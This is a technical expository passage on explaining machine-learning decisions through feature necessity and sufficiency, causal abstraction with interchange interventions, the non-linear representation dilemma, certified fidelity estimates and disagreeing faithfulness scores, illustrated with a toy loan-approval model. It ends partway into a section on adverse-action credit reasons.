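The formula gives (0.75 − 0.25)/0.75 = 2/3 for income at the bank, which is correct. It also gives 2/3 for the postcode, where the true value is zero, because the postcode is linked to approval only through income. An experiment that reset postcodes would reveal this. Half of all applicants would still get the loan with p = 0, and the correction that Tian and Pearl derive for confounding is then

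(0.25 − 0.5)/(3/8) = −2/3,

which cancels the error exactly.

For employment, the formula gives zero, because half of the employed and half of the unemployed get the loan. The true PN is 1/2. Employment is not confounded here, but its effect is not monotone, since it helps people with good incomes and poor savings and hurts people with poor incomes and good savings. Without monotonicity, even a perfect randomised trial would show only that the PN of employment lies between 0 and 1.

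These problems largely disappear for a trained model, because we can run it twice on the same file. We can say that Ana's income was necessary for her loan and that Ben's job was not necessary for his without using probabilities. We need probabilities when we average over people or replacement values, and someone has to choose which people and values to use. Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, treat the trained model as the causal model and let each feature change independently. They accept that advice to applicants must also account for the causal links between features.

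They used this approach to test the rankings from LIME and SHAP. On income and German credit data, changing features outside the top three reversed more decisions than changing any of the top three. On a hospital admissions model with over 200 features, changing LIME's third-ranked feature reversed more decisions than changing its first. These results are a good reason not to assume that the features ranked most important are necessary, though they do not prove the rankings wrong by LIME's and SHAP's own standards.

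The assumptions are needed again when the target is the true label instead of the model's output. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Trustworthy Explanation*, estimate whether each selected word in a review is both necessary and sufficient for its sentiment label. They can't observe what label a person would have given a changed review, so they assume versions of exogeneity and monotonicity, and in practice use a lower bound that requires weaker assumptions. In a simulation, two features determined the label and a third was a noisy copy of one of them. The true pair predicted the label as accurately as all three features did, but the pair had the highest causal score.

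### FANS, a worked estimator

A neural network's inputs are rarely yes-or-no facts, and an explanation usually contains several of them, so it is unclear what the absence of the cause would mean. *Feature Attribution with Necessity and Sufficiency via Dual-stage Perturbation Test* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method called FANS, which redefines the cause as perturbing the features in a set S and the effect as a noticeable change in the prediction. Perturbing S means replacing each of its features, with probability one half, by a baseline value. FANS approximates "S was not perturbed" by "everything except S was perturbed", which is convenient but not equivalent.

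Under these definitions, PN is the probability that, in cases where perturbing S changed the prediction, perturbing the other features instead would have left it unchanged. PS is the probability that, in cases where perturbing the other features left the prediction unchanged, perturbing S would have changed it. FANS estimates each probability in two stages. In the factual stage, it resamples observed inputs, giving more weight to those that resemble the target and show the required response. In the intervention stage, it perturbs the other part of those inputs (the other features for PN, S for PS) and counts how often the prediction changes.

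Suppose we test {e, i} for Ana, with zeros as the baseline and exact matches instead of approximate ones. PN uses the applicants with Ana's job and income, who are Ana herself and Ben. Changing their savings or postcode never affects the decision, so PN is 1. PS uses the applicants with Ana's savings and postcode, who are Ana and the refused man in the sixth row. When we perturb job and income, Ana loses her loan three times in four and the man stays refused, so PS is 3/8. The same calculation for {e, p} gives a PN of 1/2 and a PS of 1/6. FANS would select {e, i}, the right pair, again because it runs the model on hypothetical applicants.

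FANS scores a set of features by its probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS), which is the sum of the probability of necessity (PN) and the probability of sufficiency (PS), each weighted by how often its starting condition occurs. It sets the size of the neighbourhood by a standard statistical rule, and the threshold for a noticeable change at the largest change in the prediction that tiny random noise produces. It searches for the best set with a soft mask, much as L2X does.

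Chen and colleagues compared FANS with 18 other methods on three image datasets and three graph datasets, though not every method on every dataset. FANS came first on most measures, sometimes by a wide margin. On Citeseer, a network of scientific papers, removing the features it highlighted changed 76% of predictions, compared with 52% for the next best method. When the researchers switched off the necessity part, the selected features still preserved the prediction, but removing them changed far fewer predictions. On a synthetic graph, the only dataset with known correct explanations, FANS found 58% of the correct features in its top 12, behind two other methods at 62% and 60%.

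### Sufficient sets and necessary sets can differ

*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) uses a different definition of necessity. A set is sufficient if the model's average output stays close to the original when only that set is shown. It is necessary if, when only that set is hidden, the average output falls back to the baseline, which is what the model returns on average when it sees nothing. The two conditions are combined into one score,

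α × (sufficiency gap) + (1 − α) × (necessity gap),

and the task is to minimise this for a given number of features. If the best total is ε, the sufficiency gap is at most ε/α and the necessity gap at most ε/(1 − α).

Being both sufficient and necessary usually takes more features than being only one of them. The paper proves that if a sufficient set has τ₁ features, a necessary set has τ₂, and adding features never removes either property, then some set with at least max(τ₁, τ₂) but fewer than τ₁ + τ₂ features is both sufficient and necessary.

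The sufficient and necessary sets differed on brain scans that contained several haemorrhages. The sufficient set marked one or two of them, which were enough for the classifier to detect bleeding. The necessary set included at least part of every haemorrhage, because any one left visible could keep the prediction high. The researchers also tested four existing methods, including Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP, on 20 scans. Several of these methods found sufficient sets, but none found necessary ones.

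A set of features can be necessary in this sense even if hiding it wouldn't flip the decision. In one scan, hiding the necessary set lowered the classifier's output to about 0.64, which is its output for the average image. With a cut-off of 0.5, that would still count as bleeding.

The result also depends on how we draw the hidden values. If we draw Ana's income given her postcode, the drawn income always passes, so her income alone is not necessary. If we draw it from the overall distribution, the average output falls to the baseline of 0.5, so her income is necessary. The paper draws hidden values given the shown ones in its experiments on tabular data, and acknowledges that this choice affects the explanations.

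### Causes that made no difference

Ben's approval is awkward for all these definitions because the rule approved him for having a job and a passing income, yet his job was not necessary. Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, discuss a similar case at an invented bank that checks men's credit and rejects all women. Alice, who has bad credit, is rejected without a credit check. She would still have been rejected if only her gender were different, because she would have failed the check, or if only her credit were different, because the bank rejects all women.

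Theories of actual causation, developed in philosophy and AI, solve this problem by holding part of the process at its actual value. Alice did not fail a credit check, because she never had one. If we hold that fact fixed and change her gender to male, she gets the loan. There is no fact we could hold fixed that would make her credit affect the decision, so her gender was the cause. The facts held fixed are called witnesses.

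The same method works for Ben if we split the bank's rule into two routes, "employed and income passes" and "unemployed and savings pass". He was approved through the first route, and the second was closed. If we keep the second route closed and take away his job, he loses the loan. His job and income are therefore causes and his savings are not, which matches the explanation for Ana. But the method requires access to the steps inside the model, and the answer depends on how we divide them.

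Checking every possible set of witnesses takes exponential time. Urbaniak and colleagues instead choose a probability distribution over candidate causes and witnesses, sample from it and average the results. Their exact search reached its 60-minute limit at 17 variables. Sampling reached between 73 and 145 variables, depending on the test, and at 89 it still identified causes correctly 85% of the time. Sampling can miss a rare witness that matters, so in the worst case it saves no time. The method also needs a causal model that can simulate what would have happened. Fitting one to loan applicants is a research project in itself, but a computer program's own steps can already serve as the model.

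Editing inputs is also difficult when the features depend on each other over time. *Beyond Sufficiency* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a heart trace in which one abnormal segment is the real evidence of a heart attack and another usually accompanies it. Either segment alone may preserve the model's diagnosis, but if the model relies mainly on the first, only removing the first changes the diagnosis. The paper's method, TimePNS, first learns a mask that preserves the prediction. It also learns a set of underlying factors and how they influence each other. It then changes one factor at a time, calculates the effect on later moments, converts the result back into a signal and records how much the model's confidence falls. It uses these drops to refine the mask.

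For one epilepsy recording, TimePNS and two earlier methods each selected half of the time steps, and all three selections preserved the prediction. Removing TimePNS's selection lowered the model's confidence by 0.740, while removing the selection made by TimeX, one of the earlier methods, lowered it by 0.001. TimePNS had the best overall precision-recall score on all three synthetic datasets with known answers, but never the best recall, so it may leave out some relevant time steps. *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity* (2026) extends PNS from single inputs to regions of inputs.

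### Features that language models cite

One can test a language model's stated reasons for its decisions in the same way. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues did this in *Necessary or Sufficient?* (September 2026) for two tasks, each with 100 synthetic cases. In the first, the model matched a client, described by 18 features such as age and financial goals, with one of 13 financial advisors. In the second, it rated a prompt's risk from 1 to 5. Each prompt combined an ordinary request with three or four risky segments from eight categories, such as profanity or attempts to extract data.

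For every case, the model gave its decision and ranked the three features that had most influenced the decision. It had to choose feature names from a fixed list because free wording made the answers unstable. Its instructions were to consider whether changing a feature would change the outcome, and whether that feature alone would determine it.

To measure necessity, the researchers replaced one client feature with a very different value or deleted one risky segment, then recorded how often the decision changed over three runs. To measure sufficiency, they kept one feature, removed the other client features or risky segments, and recorded how often the original decision returned. They kept the list of advisors and the ordinary request in every test.

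The eight models were Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and GPT-5.4 at four levels of reasoning effort, so five distinct models. These are the averages over all eight:

| | Advisor choice | Risk rating |
|---|---|---|
| An uncited feature beat the weakest cited one on necessity | 57.6% | 25.8% |
| An uncited feature beat the weakest cited one on sufficiency | 58.1% | 8.9% |
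| Correlation of the stated order with necessity | 0.349 | 0.431 |
| Correlation of the stated order with sufficiency | 0.354 | 0.580 |

In the advisor task, changing the first feature cited altered the decision 73% of the time, compared with 58% for the second and 48% for the third. But changing the strongest uncited feature altered it 70% of the time. In the risk task, models cited jailbreak attempts most often, although harmful requests and requests for illegal advice affected the rating more.

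More reasoning helped GPT-5.4 choose features. In the advisor task, the share of answers that left out a more sufficient feature fell from 76% without reasoning to 60%, 48% and 40% at low, medium and high effort. In the risk task, it fell from 25% to 3%. The order of the cited features did not improve as steadily. Its correlation with necessity in the advisor task rose from 0.194 to 0.452 at medium effort, then fell to 0.353 at high effort.

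The headline percentages probably make the explanations look worse than they are. In the advisor task, they come from comparing the weakest of three cited features with the strongest of about 15 uncited ones, and with only three runs per feature, some uncited features will score highly by luck. The risk task has at most four features to choose from, which partly explains its lower rates. When Pawar and colleagues compared all three cited features with the three highest-scoring uncited ones, the cited features did about as well, averaging 0.584 against 0.561 for necessity and 0.264 against 0.261 for sufficiency.

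The necessity scores also depend on how the feature is edited. In a check on Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, replacing the top-cited risky segment with one from a contrasting category changed the rating 71% of the time. Replacing it with different wording from the same category still changed the rating 31% of the time, and this figure was about the same for the second and third features. Because even a one-point change in the rating counted, much of the measured necessity may be sensitivity to wording.

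Testing features one at a time has the same weakness here as in Ben's case. If a client's age and financial goals each point to the same advisor, changing either alone may not change the model's decision, so both would appear unnecessary even if the model relied on them.

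## Causal abstraction and features inside the network

Ben's approval has two sufficient reasons, {e, i} and {i, s}, and finding out which one the model used requires access to its internal steps. Causal abstraction is a definition that compares a network's internal activations with a simpler causal model, based on whether the two respond in the same way when someone intervenes on them.

### Two networks with the same decisions

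Suppose the bank has two small neural networks. Network A has two internal units, h = (e and i) and k = (not e and s), and approves if either is on. Network B has the same two units and a third, m = (i and s), and approves if any of the three is on. The third unit never changes a decision, because an applicant whose income and savings both pass turns on h if employed and k if not. The networks therefore agree on all sixteen inputs, on-data and off-data, so precision, contrastive sets, the probability of necessity and every other quantity that depends only on inputs and decisions are the same for both.

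Networks A and B handle Ben differently inside. Only h is on in network A, while both h and m are on in network B, so his savings also support the decision there. We can expose this difference by overwriting h with 0, its value for the employed applicant in the third row, whom the bank refused because his income did not qualify.

| Ben's file | h | k | m | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A, undisturbed | 1 | 0 | | approve |
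| Network A, h set to 0 | 0 | 0 | | refuse |
| Network B, undisturbed | 1 | 0 | 1 | approve |
| Network B, h set to 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | approve |

Editing the form can't reproduce this test, because any edit to Ben's file that turns off h also changes k or m. Taking away his job turns on k, and making his income fail turns off m.

### Matching a network to a simpler model

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives the general theory. A causal model is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from others. An intervention replaces a variable's rule with a fixed value and recomputes everything downstream. By this definition, a neural network is a causal model with one variable per unit, but it is too large to understand. The explanation is a second, smaller causal model whose variables mean something to people. For the bank, it could have a variable H for "approved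 by the employed route", a variable K for "approved by the unemployed route", and a decision that is positive if either is true.

An alignment map connects the two. It assigns a group of units to each variable of the small model, with no unit in two groups, and translates the activations of each group into a value of the variable. Units that match nothing are left over. If τ is this translation, the small model is an abstraction of the network when

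τ(network after an intervention) = small model after the matching intervention

for every intervention that the map can translate. Agreement on ordinary inputs is only the special case in which nobody intervenes. The two-route model is an abstraction of network A. With h matched to H and k to K, it fails for network B, although a model with a third route would fit.

Most settings of a real network's units never occur, so researchers usually use only interchange interventions, which give an internal part the value it takes on another input. The input that supplies the value is called the source, and the input under study is called the base. In the following test, Ben is the base and the third-row applicant is the source.

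1. Run the network on the source and record h, which is 0.
2. Run the network on Ben with h held at 0. The other units compute their values from Ben's file as usual. Record the decision.
3. Do the same in the small model. H takes its value from the source ("no"), K takes its value from Ben's file (also "no"), and the model predicts a refusal.
4. Compare the two decisions. Network A matches the prediction and network B doesn't.

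Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the proportion of such tests in which the network and the small model give the same output. If every source input is the same as its base input, the swaps change nothing, and IIA is just the proportion of inputs on which the two models give the same output.

There are 64 ways to choose a base and a source from the bank's eight kinds of applicant. If we swap h, network A matches the two-route model in all 64. Network B matches it in 58, an IIA of 90.6%. All six failures are among the eight pairs with Ben as the base, so the accuracy for him is only 25%.

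Geiger and colleagues allow imperfect matches through approximate abstraction. The user chooses a measure of similarity between the two results, a probability distribution over interventions and a statistic to summarise the scores. IIA scores similarity as 1 if the outputs are the same and 0 otherwise, then takes the average. Taking the worst case instead would give network B a score of zero.

### Distributed alignment search

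In trained networks, a single unit rarely represents a single concept. Geiger and colleagues give an example in which a layer stores two yes-or-no inputs in two units, but rotated by 20°. Each unit holds a mixture of both inputs, so swapping one unit's value transfers part of each input. Rotating the coordinates back separates the two inputs perfectly.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for a suitable rotation automatically. It takes the activations of a layer on the base and on the source, rotates both, replaces some of the base's rotated coordinates with the source's, rotates the result back and lets the network continue. If R is the rotation and P keeps only the coordinates to be swapped, the new activations are

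R⁻¹( R·base − P·R·base + P·R·source ).

For each swap, the small model determines the output that the network should give if the swapped coordinates hold the variable. DAS adjusts R by gradient descent to make that output more probable, while keeping the network's weights fixed. In the standard version, the user chooses in advance how many coordinates to swap.

The method has found structure that a search over whole units missed. In the hierarchical equality task, the input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the results. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a trained network in which no group of units corresponded to the pair checks, but rotating a hidden layer revealed them.

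DAS can also fail to find a variable. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) searched two checkpoints of a language model for the carried digit in four-digit addition, using a version of DAS that also learns how many coordinates to swap. On 64 new pairs of problems, swapping the supposed carry produced the exact predicted answer for one pair (1.6%) in one checkpoint and eight pairs (12.5%) in the other. Accuracy was just as poor on the pairs used to choose between training runs, so the search had never found a good alignment. The models could still have a carry variable in another place or form.

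High IIA scores are harder to interpret. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026), which uses DAS to study how models keep track of people's pronouns, takes a high score to mean that the network faithfully implements the hypothesis. Whether that follows depends on which kinds of alignment map are allowed.

### The non-linear representation dilemma

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be a rotation. Any reversible function from a layer's activations to a new set of coordinates will do. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with this much freedom, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it. The theorem covers interchange interventions and rests on five assumptions:

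- The possible inputs form a countable set, as texts and digital images do.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- In every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in the right order, to match one to each variable of the algorithm and leave at least one spare in every layer.
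- The network gives the right answer on every ordinary input.

The result depends mostly on the second and third assumptions. Because a layer's activations identify the input, the map can assign them the value that the algorithm's variable should have for that input. When someone swaps that value, the map computes the algorithm's new output and selects activations that make the network produce the same output. The match is perfect, but the map itself performs the algorithm's computation. Sutter and colleagues prove the second assumption for transformers (the usual architecture of language models) with random initial weights, ignoring rounding. They acknowledge that the third can fail in theory, though language models seem able to produce all their outputs in practice.

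The researchers then tried to find such maps, since the theorem only guarantees that they exist. They used reversible neural networks as the non-linear maps and trained them in the same way as DAS. On hierarchical equality, rotations gave a much lower IIA in the third layer of a small trained network than in the first, which would suggest that the intermediate checks are easiest to find in early layers. With the non-linear map, IIA was close to perfect in every layer and this pattern disappeared. On an untrained network with random weights, the most complex map reached an IIA of over 80%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

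They then tested Pythia, a family of language models, on a task called indirect object identification. A sentence introduces two people, say Juana and Kristi, and ends just after "Kristi gave it to", so the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the two larger models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned the task, but non-linear maps reached 100% IIA on randomly initialised models of every size. For the largest model, an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly throughout training, although the model didn't begin to get the task right until after about 3,000 steps.

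The experiments therefore go beyond the theorem, which assumes a network that can do the task. But a third algorithm for hierarchical equality, which stores a copy of the first object, stayed near 50% even with the non-linear map, probably because the map was too small.

Some networks may store variables non-linearly, and a user who allows only rotations could miss them. But if the user allows any map, they will find whatever variables they look for.

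### Restricting the map to linear functions

The usual reply is to allow only linear maps. This assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks store concepts as directions or flat subspaces. Geiger, Harding and Icard list work in which researchers found linear variables for arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall and much else. They wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. Such representations do occur in some small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences, which store each symbol's position in the magnitude of a vector, so that the symbols are layered like an onion.

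The Pythia results also give some support for linear maps. IIA with linear maps rose during training roughly in step with the model's performance, and was nearly perfect only at the end. But it was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so even a linear map may have added some ability the model lacked.

Network B shows how a linear map can go wrong. Suppose it adds up its three units and approves if the total is above ½. We can replace the coordinates h, k and m with h, k and r = m − h − k, which is a reversible linear change. For Ben, r = 1 − 1 − 0 = 0. If we now change h to 0 while keeping k and r fixed, m becomes r + h + k = 0. The swap therefore turns off both h and m, and the network refuses Ben, as the two-route model predicts. In the new coordinates the total is 2(h + k) + r, and r is always 0 or −1, so every other swap also matches the model's prediction. Without any change to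 the network, the IIA rises from 90.6% to 100%.

Rotations are stricter, and with the cut-off at ½, no rotation that gives each route a single direction can get a perfect score. Raising the cut-off to 0.9 doesn't change any decision, but it allows a suitable rotation to get a perfect score too.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, find the same problem in language models. They start with a thought experiment about a model that correctly chooses between "is" and "are" by whether the subject is singular. They add a unit that is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones, but connect it to nothing downstream, so it can't affect the model's behaviour. They then let the alignment map use the diagonal between this unit and the direction that controls "is" and "are". When the source sentence is about a woman and the base sentence is about a man, the two differ by 2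 on the gender unit. A swap along the diagonal splits that difference, moving the base by 1 on the gender unit and by 1 towards "are". If that is enough to cross the decision boundary, the model appears to use plural verbs for women.

They call this a parasite feature. It needs one direction that separates the inputs and another that steers the output, but the model doesn't have to connect them. They prove that if the inputs form tight enough clusters along the first direction and lie far enough from the boundary on the second, a reversible linear map can always join the two directions. A similar theorem holds for rotations under stricter conditions.

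In Pythia-1b, a trained map made the subject's gender control the number of the verb. The map, a rotation followed by a linear map on only two coordinates, worked much better than a rotation alone.

A plausible hypothesis is more worrying than that rule, which nobody would propose as an account of English grammar. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, and a published benchmark suggests that it might compute whether to carry a one. If so, replacing the carry in 27 + 64 with the carry from 18 + 11, which is zero, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find a variable for the carry, but the slightly richer map found one.

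The researchers moved activations around the two-dimensional plane identified by the map and recorded the answers to see what the plane represented. One direction separated sums with a carry from sums without. Moving activations in the perpendicular direction changed the answer by ten. On ordinary inputs, both kinds of sum lay in the region where the answer stays the same, so the difference between them had no effect. When the researchers repeated this on real subject-verb agreement, singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs.

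They also deleted the plane from the model's activations, and accuracy on addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting random planes gave an average accuracy of 99.12%. The plane can control the answer, but the model adds almost as well without it. Sutter and colleagues note that other parts of a model can compensate for a missing one, so the test is strong evidence but not conclusive. In Network B, for example, deleting h leaves Ben's decision unchanged even though h helps to produce it.

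### Limits on capacity and tests on new inputs

Another reply is to allow more general maps but limit their complexity. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also notes that several alignments can fit the same pair of models, and it defines its representations using linear maps that never lengthen a vector. Such a rule would exclude the map that made the two-route model fit network B, because that map stretches some vectors, but it would allow the rotation that works at a cut-off of 0.9.

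Such limits assume that the network stores a variable in a way that is simple by the chosen measure. One can also plot accuracy against complexity and look for a map that is both accurate and simple, but there is no theory for deciding how large a gain in accuracy justifies an extra layer.

A third reply is to test the alignment on new inputs. In the indirect object task, Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained a non-linear map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names. The IIA was low, which suggests the map had memorised facts about particular names.

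Geiger, Harding and Icard base their answer to the theorem on this idea. They accept that, with unrestricted maps, every network implements every suitable algorithm in a minimal sense, because the map lets someone control the network in the algorithm's terms. They discuss a circuit for hierarchical equality in which one part checks the first pair, but the output ignores this check and copies another part that computes the final answer directly from all four objects. Under a suitable change of variables, the circuit still counts as implementing the step-by-step algorithm. They think people who object to this are really objecting to a bad explanation. A good explanation should predict what the system will do on untried inputs or after further training, which an alignment foreign to how the network works is unlikely to do.

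This seems the most promising of the three replies, but it makes the verdict depend on which new inputs one tries. New examples of the same kind are not enough. The non-linear maps that fitted random networks were scored on held-out test data, and so were the parasite features. In the bank example, the misleading linear map works on every possible applicant, so testing more applicants could not expose it, but looking directly at m would.

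### Information that the network doesn't use

Mutual information has a similar problem. If every layer maps different inputs to different activations, each layer's activations determine the input and therefore contain the full bit of information about the bank's decision. This is true even in a network with random weights that computes something else. To get a more useful answer, researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a particular variable from the activations. But a powerful probe may learn to compute the variable itself, just as a powerful alignment map can, and researchers never settled how powerful probes should be.

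Even a simple probe shows only that the information is there. Suppose network A has an extra unit that copies the applicant's income and has no outgoing connections. The unit carries 0.189 bits about the decision, the same as income itself, but swapping its value never changes the decision. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore say that an internal state represents something only if it carries the information, the system uses that information for the task, and the state can be wrong.

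The main advantage of interchange interventions over the information criteria is that they test whether the network uses a feature. If the small model predicts that a swap will change the output and the output stays the same, that counts against the explanation, however much information the activations carry. A successful swap proves that the chosen direction can control the output, but the parasite features show that the network may not rely on that direction when nobody intervenes. Checking whether it does takes further tests, such as deleting the direction or examining where ordinary inputs lie.

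### Certified Interventional Fidelity

Nobody can try every pair of inputs on a real network, so a published IIA is an estimate from a sample. Researchers often check the results as they come in and stop once they seem good enough, which makes the estimate look more certain than it is. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) proposes a method (CIF) that gives guarantees for such scores.

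CIF certifies the average of a score between 0 and 1 over stated distributions of inputs and interventions. One possible score is whether a network and its simplified version agree after a swap, and its average is the IIA. Another is the share of a behaviour that returns when one restores part of a disrupted network.

If the number of tests n is fixed in advance, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality puts the true average within

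√( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

of the observed one, with probability at least 1 − δ. At 95% confidence, 1,000 tests give a margin of about 4.3 percentage points. This guarantee no longer holds if the researcher keeps checking and stops at a convenient moment. CIF therefore uses confidence sequences, which are intervals that hold at every sample size simultaneously. The simple kind divides the permitted error δ among all possible stopping points, which makes the intervals wider.

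A more efficient kind works through imaginary bets. For each candidate value v of the true average, a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets against v. After n tests with scores B₁, B₂ and so on, he has

(1 + λ₁(B₁ − v)) × (1 + λ₂(B₂ − v)) × … × (1 + λₙ(Bₙ − v)),

where he chooses each stake λ before seeing the next score. If v is the true average, the bets are fair, and the chance that his money ever reaches 20 units is at most one in 20. CIF rules out any v for which it does. When nearly all the scores are the same, the gambler gets rich quickly on wrong values, so the interval shrinks much faster than Hoeffding's.

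Researchers may also want to focus on swaps that seem likely to fail. CIF mixes these swaps with ordinary ones and weights the results to correct for the imbalance, so the certified average still applies to the original distribution.

Asiaee tested the method on a network that classifies handwritten digits, with simplified versions that kept 64, 128 or 256 of the 512 units in one layer. Each retained unit had a fixed probability of being swapped in each test. At a swap probability of 10%, the best version, which kept the 256 units whose activations varied most, had an estimated IIA of 99.0%. The betting method needed 64 tests to certify that this version's IIA was at least 90%, while Hoeffding's method needed 1,141. At a swap probability of 50%, the same version scored 68.9%, and no simplified version could be certified at 90%.

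The experiment on GPT-2 Small, an early language model, tested whether restoring a few attention heads (components that move information between words) could recover the model's performance on indirect objects after a change to the sentence had disrupted it. Restoring 13 heads recovered 97.2% of the original performance on average, and restoring only three recovered 96.4%. The betting method certified at least 90% recovery after 102 tests for the 13 heads and 110 for the three. Hoeffding's method took 1,875 tests for the 13 heads and had not certified that level for the three by the 2,000-test limit.

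How informative a certificate is depends on the distribution of interventions behind it, as the two swap probabilities show. How disagreement is measured can matter too. In another comparison at a swap probability of 50%, Asiaee found a fidelity of 67.4% when he counted changed predictions and 57.8% when he measured the shift in predicted probabilities, and the confidence intervals did not overlap.

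Asiaee states that CIF solves an estimation problem and doesn't show that the simplified model has captured the right causal structure. If we swap h in network B between randomly chosen applicants, the true IIA of the two-route model is 90.6%, so a long enough run would certify it at 90%. With the misleading linear map, CIF could certify it at 99%, and network B would still approve Ben with h turned off.

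## Measuring these definitions on real models

Interchange interventions require access to a network's internal units and a proposed algorithm to compare them with. People who check explanations often have neither, so they edit the input and measure how the output changes. This gives simpler scores for sufficiency and necessity, which take only a few runs of the model to compute.

### Three common scores

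Let c(x) be the model's confidence in the decision it made on input x. We write x_S for the input with only the features in S kept, and x₋S for the input with those features removed. ERASER, a 2020 benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, introduced two scores:

sufficiency = c(x) − c(x_S),

comprehensiveness = c(x) − c(x₋S).

A good explanation has a low sufficiency score, because the kept features preserve the model's confidence, and a high comprehensiveness score, because the confidence falls without them. (Some papers reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is always better.)

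A third score, infidelity, applies to explanations that give every feature a number. If φ is the list of these numbers and u is a change subtracted from the input, the explanation predicts that the confidence will fall by φ·u. Infidelity is the average squared error of this prediction over random changes:

infidelity = average of ( φ·u − [c(x) − c(x − u)] )².

Ben's file at the bank has a 1 for all four features. Suppose removing a feature sets it to 0, and the model's confidence in his approval is 1 when it approves and 0 when it refuses.

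| Feature set for Ben | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| e and i | 0 | 0 |
| i and s | 0 | 1 |
| s | 0 | 0 |

The rule approved Ben because of his job and income, {e, i}, but none of the three scores singles out that set. Income and savings score better. Savings alone have a perfect sufficiency score because setting employment to 0 makes Ben unemployed, and the bank lends to unemployed people with savings. If we measure infidelity by removing one feature at a time, the best explanation gives all the credit to income, the only feature whose removal changes the decision.

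### When the scores disagree

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that any two of these scores can rank two explanations in opposite orders. The paper constructs a model with four features that gives an input 20 points when all four are present. Removing only feature 1, 2, 3 or 4 lowers this by 12, 3, 2 or 1 points, respectively. The input gets 1 point with only features 1 and 2, 7 with only features 2 and 3, 6 with only features 3 and 4, and 5 with only features 1 and 4.

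Three explanations compete, and the two features with the highest numbers form each one's feature set.

| Explanation | Feature set | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B: 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C: 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Explanation A predicts the effect of every single removal exactly, so its infidelity is zero. But its top two features are worth only 1 point by themselves, which gives it the worst sufficiency score. B badly underestimates feature 1, yet its top two features keep more points than A's or C's. C has the best comprehensiveness score because removing its top two features, 3 and 4, leaves only features 1 and 2, which are worth little together. The model isn't especially strange, since adding a feature never lowers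 its output. The proof doesn't show how often such reversals happen in practice.

Shanklin and colleagues compare scores by breaking each into three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which model responses count in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They rewrite eight published scores in this form, including the five below.

| Score | Altered inputs | Favourable response | How to combine |
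|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | random changes | the output falls by the predicted amount | average |
| Comprehensiveness | the feature set removed | the output falls | one comparison |
| Area over the perturbation curve | top-ranked image regions replaced with noise, one after another | the output falls | average |
| Prediction gap on important features | noise added to the top-ranked features | the output moves in either direction | average |
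| Sufficiency | only the feature set kept | the output stays high | one comparison |

They argue that these differences are not measurement errors, because each score correctly computes the quantity it defines. The scores also share the general idea that a faithful explanation makes a true claim about the model's behaviour. But a list of features doesn't specify that claim. It could mean that the decision depends on these features or that they are enough for it, and the user has to decide which claim matters.

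This explains the disagreement well, but the shared idea of faithfulness depends partly on which scores they chose to include. Their framework only admits scores that compare a fixed model's outputs, so it leaves out tests of a network's internal steps and ROAR, which retrains the model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes another score, which checks whether the feature attributions add up to the difference between the output and its baseline. Some methods always pass because they guarantee this by design.

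### Reasons for refusing credit

In the United States, a lender that refuses someone credit must state the principal reasons. Shanklin and colleagues use their framework to examine a procedure that researchers at Wells Fargo proposed for choosing these reasons. The procedure starts from an approved reference applicant, switches one factor at a time to the refused applicant's value, and records each change in the log-odds of default, a measure of risk. A factor's contribution is the average change it produces over all possible switching orders, which is a form of Shapley value. The lender then gives the factors with the largest contributions as its reasons.

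The first choice to justify is the reference applicant. The researchers' illustration used a strong profile, at the favourable 75th percentile on every measure. Shanklin and colleagues think someone close to the approval threshold would be better, because the notice should tell applicants where they fell short of qualifying. An example in the official guidance supports this by comparing the applicant with people at or just above the passing score.

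It is harder to decide how to treat factors that act together. In one example, a short credit history and high use of existing credit raise an applicant's risk by 4 in log-odds, but only when both are present. Late payments add 3 on their own, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method splits the joint effect into 2 and 2, so a notice that gives two reasons names late payments and inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either named factor. If the figure for credit use was a mistake, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

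The scores from the start of this section would also choose different notices:

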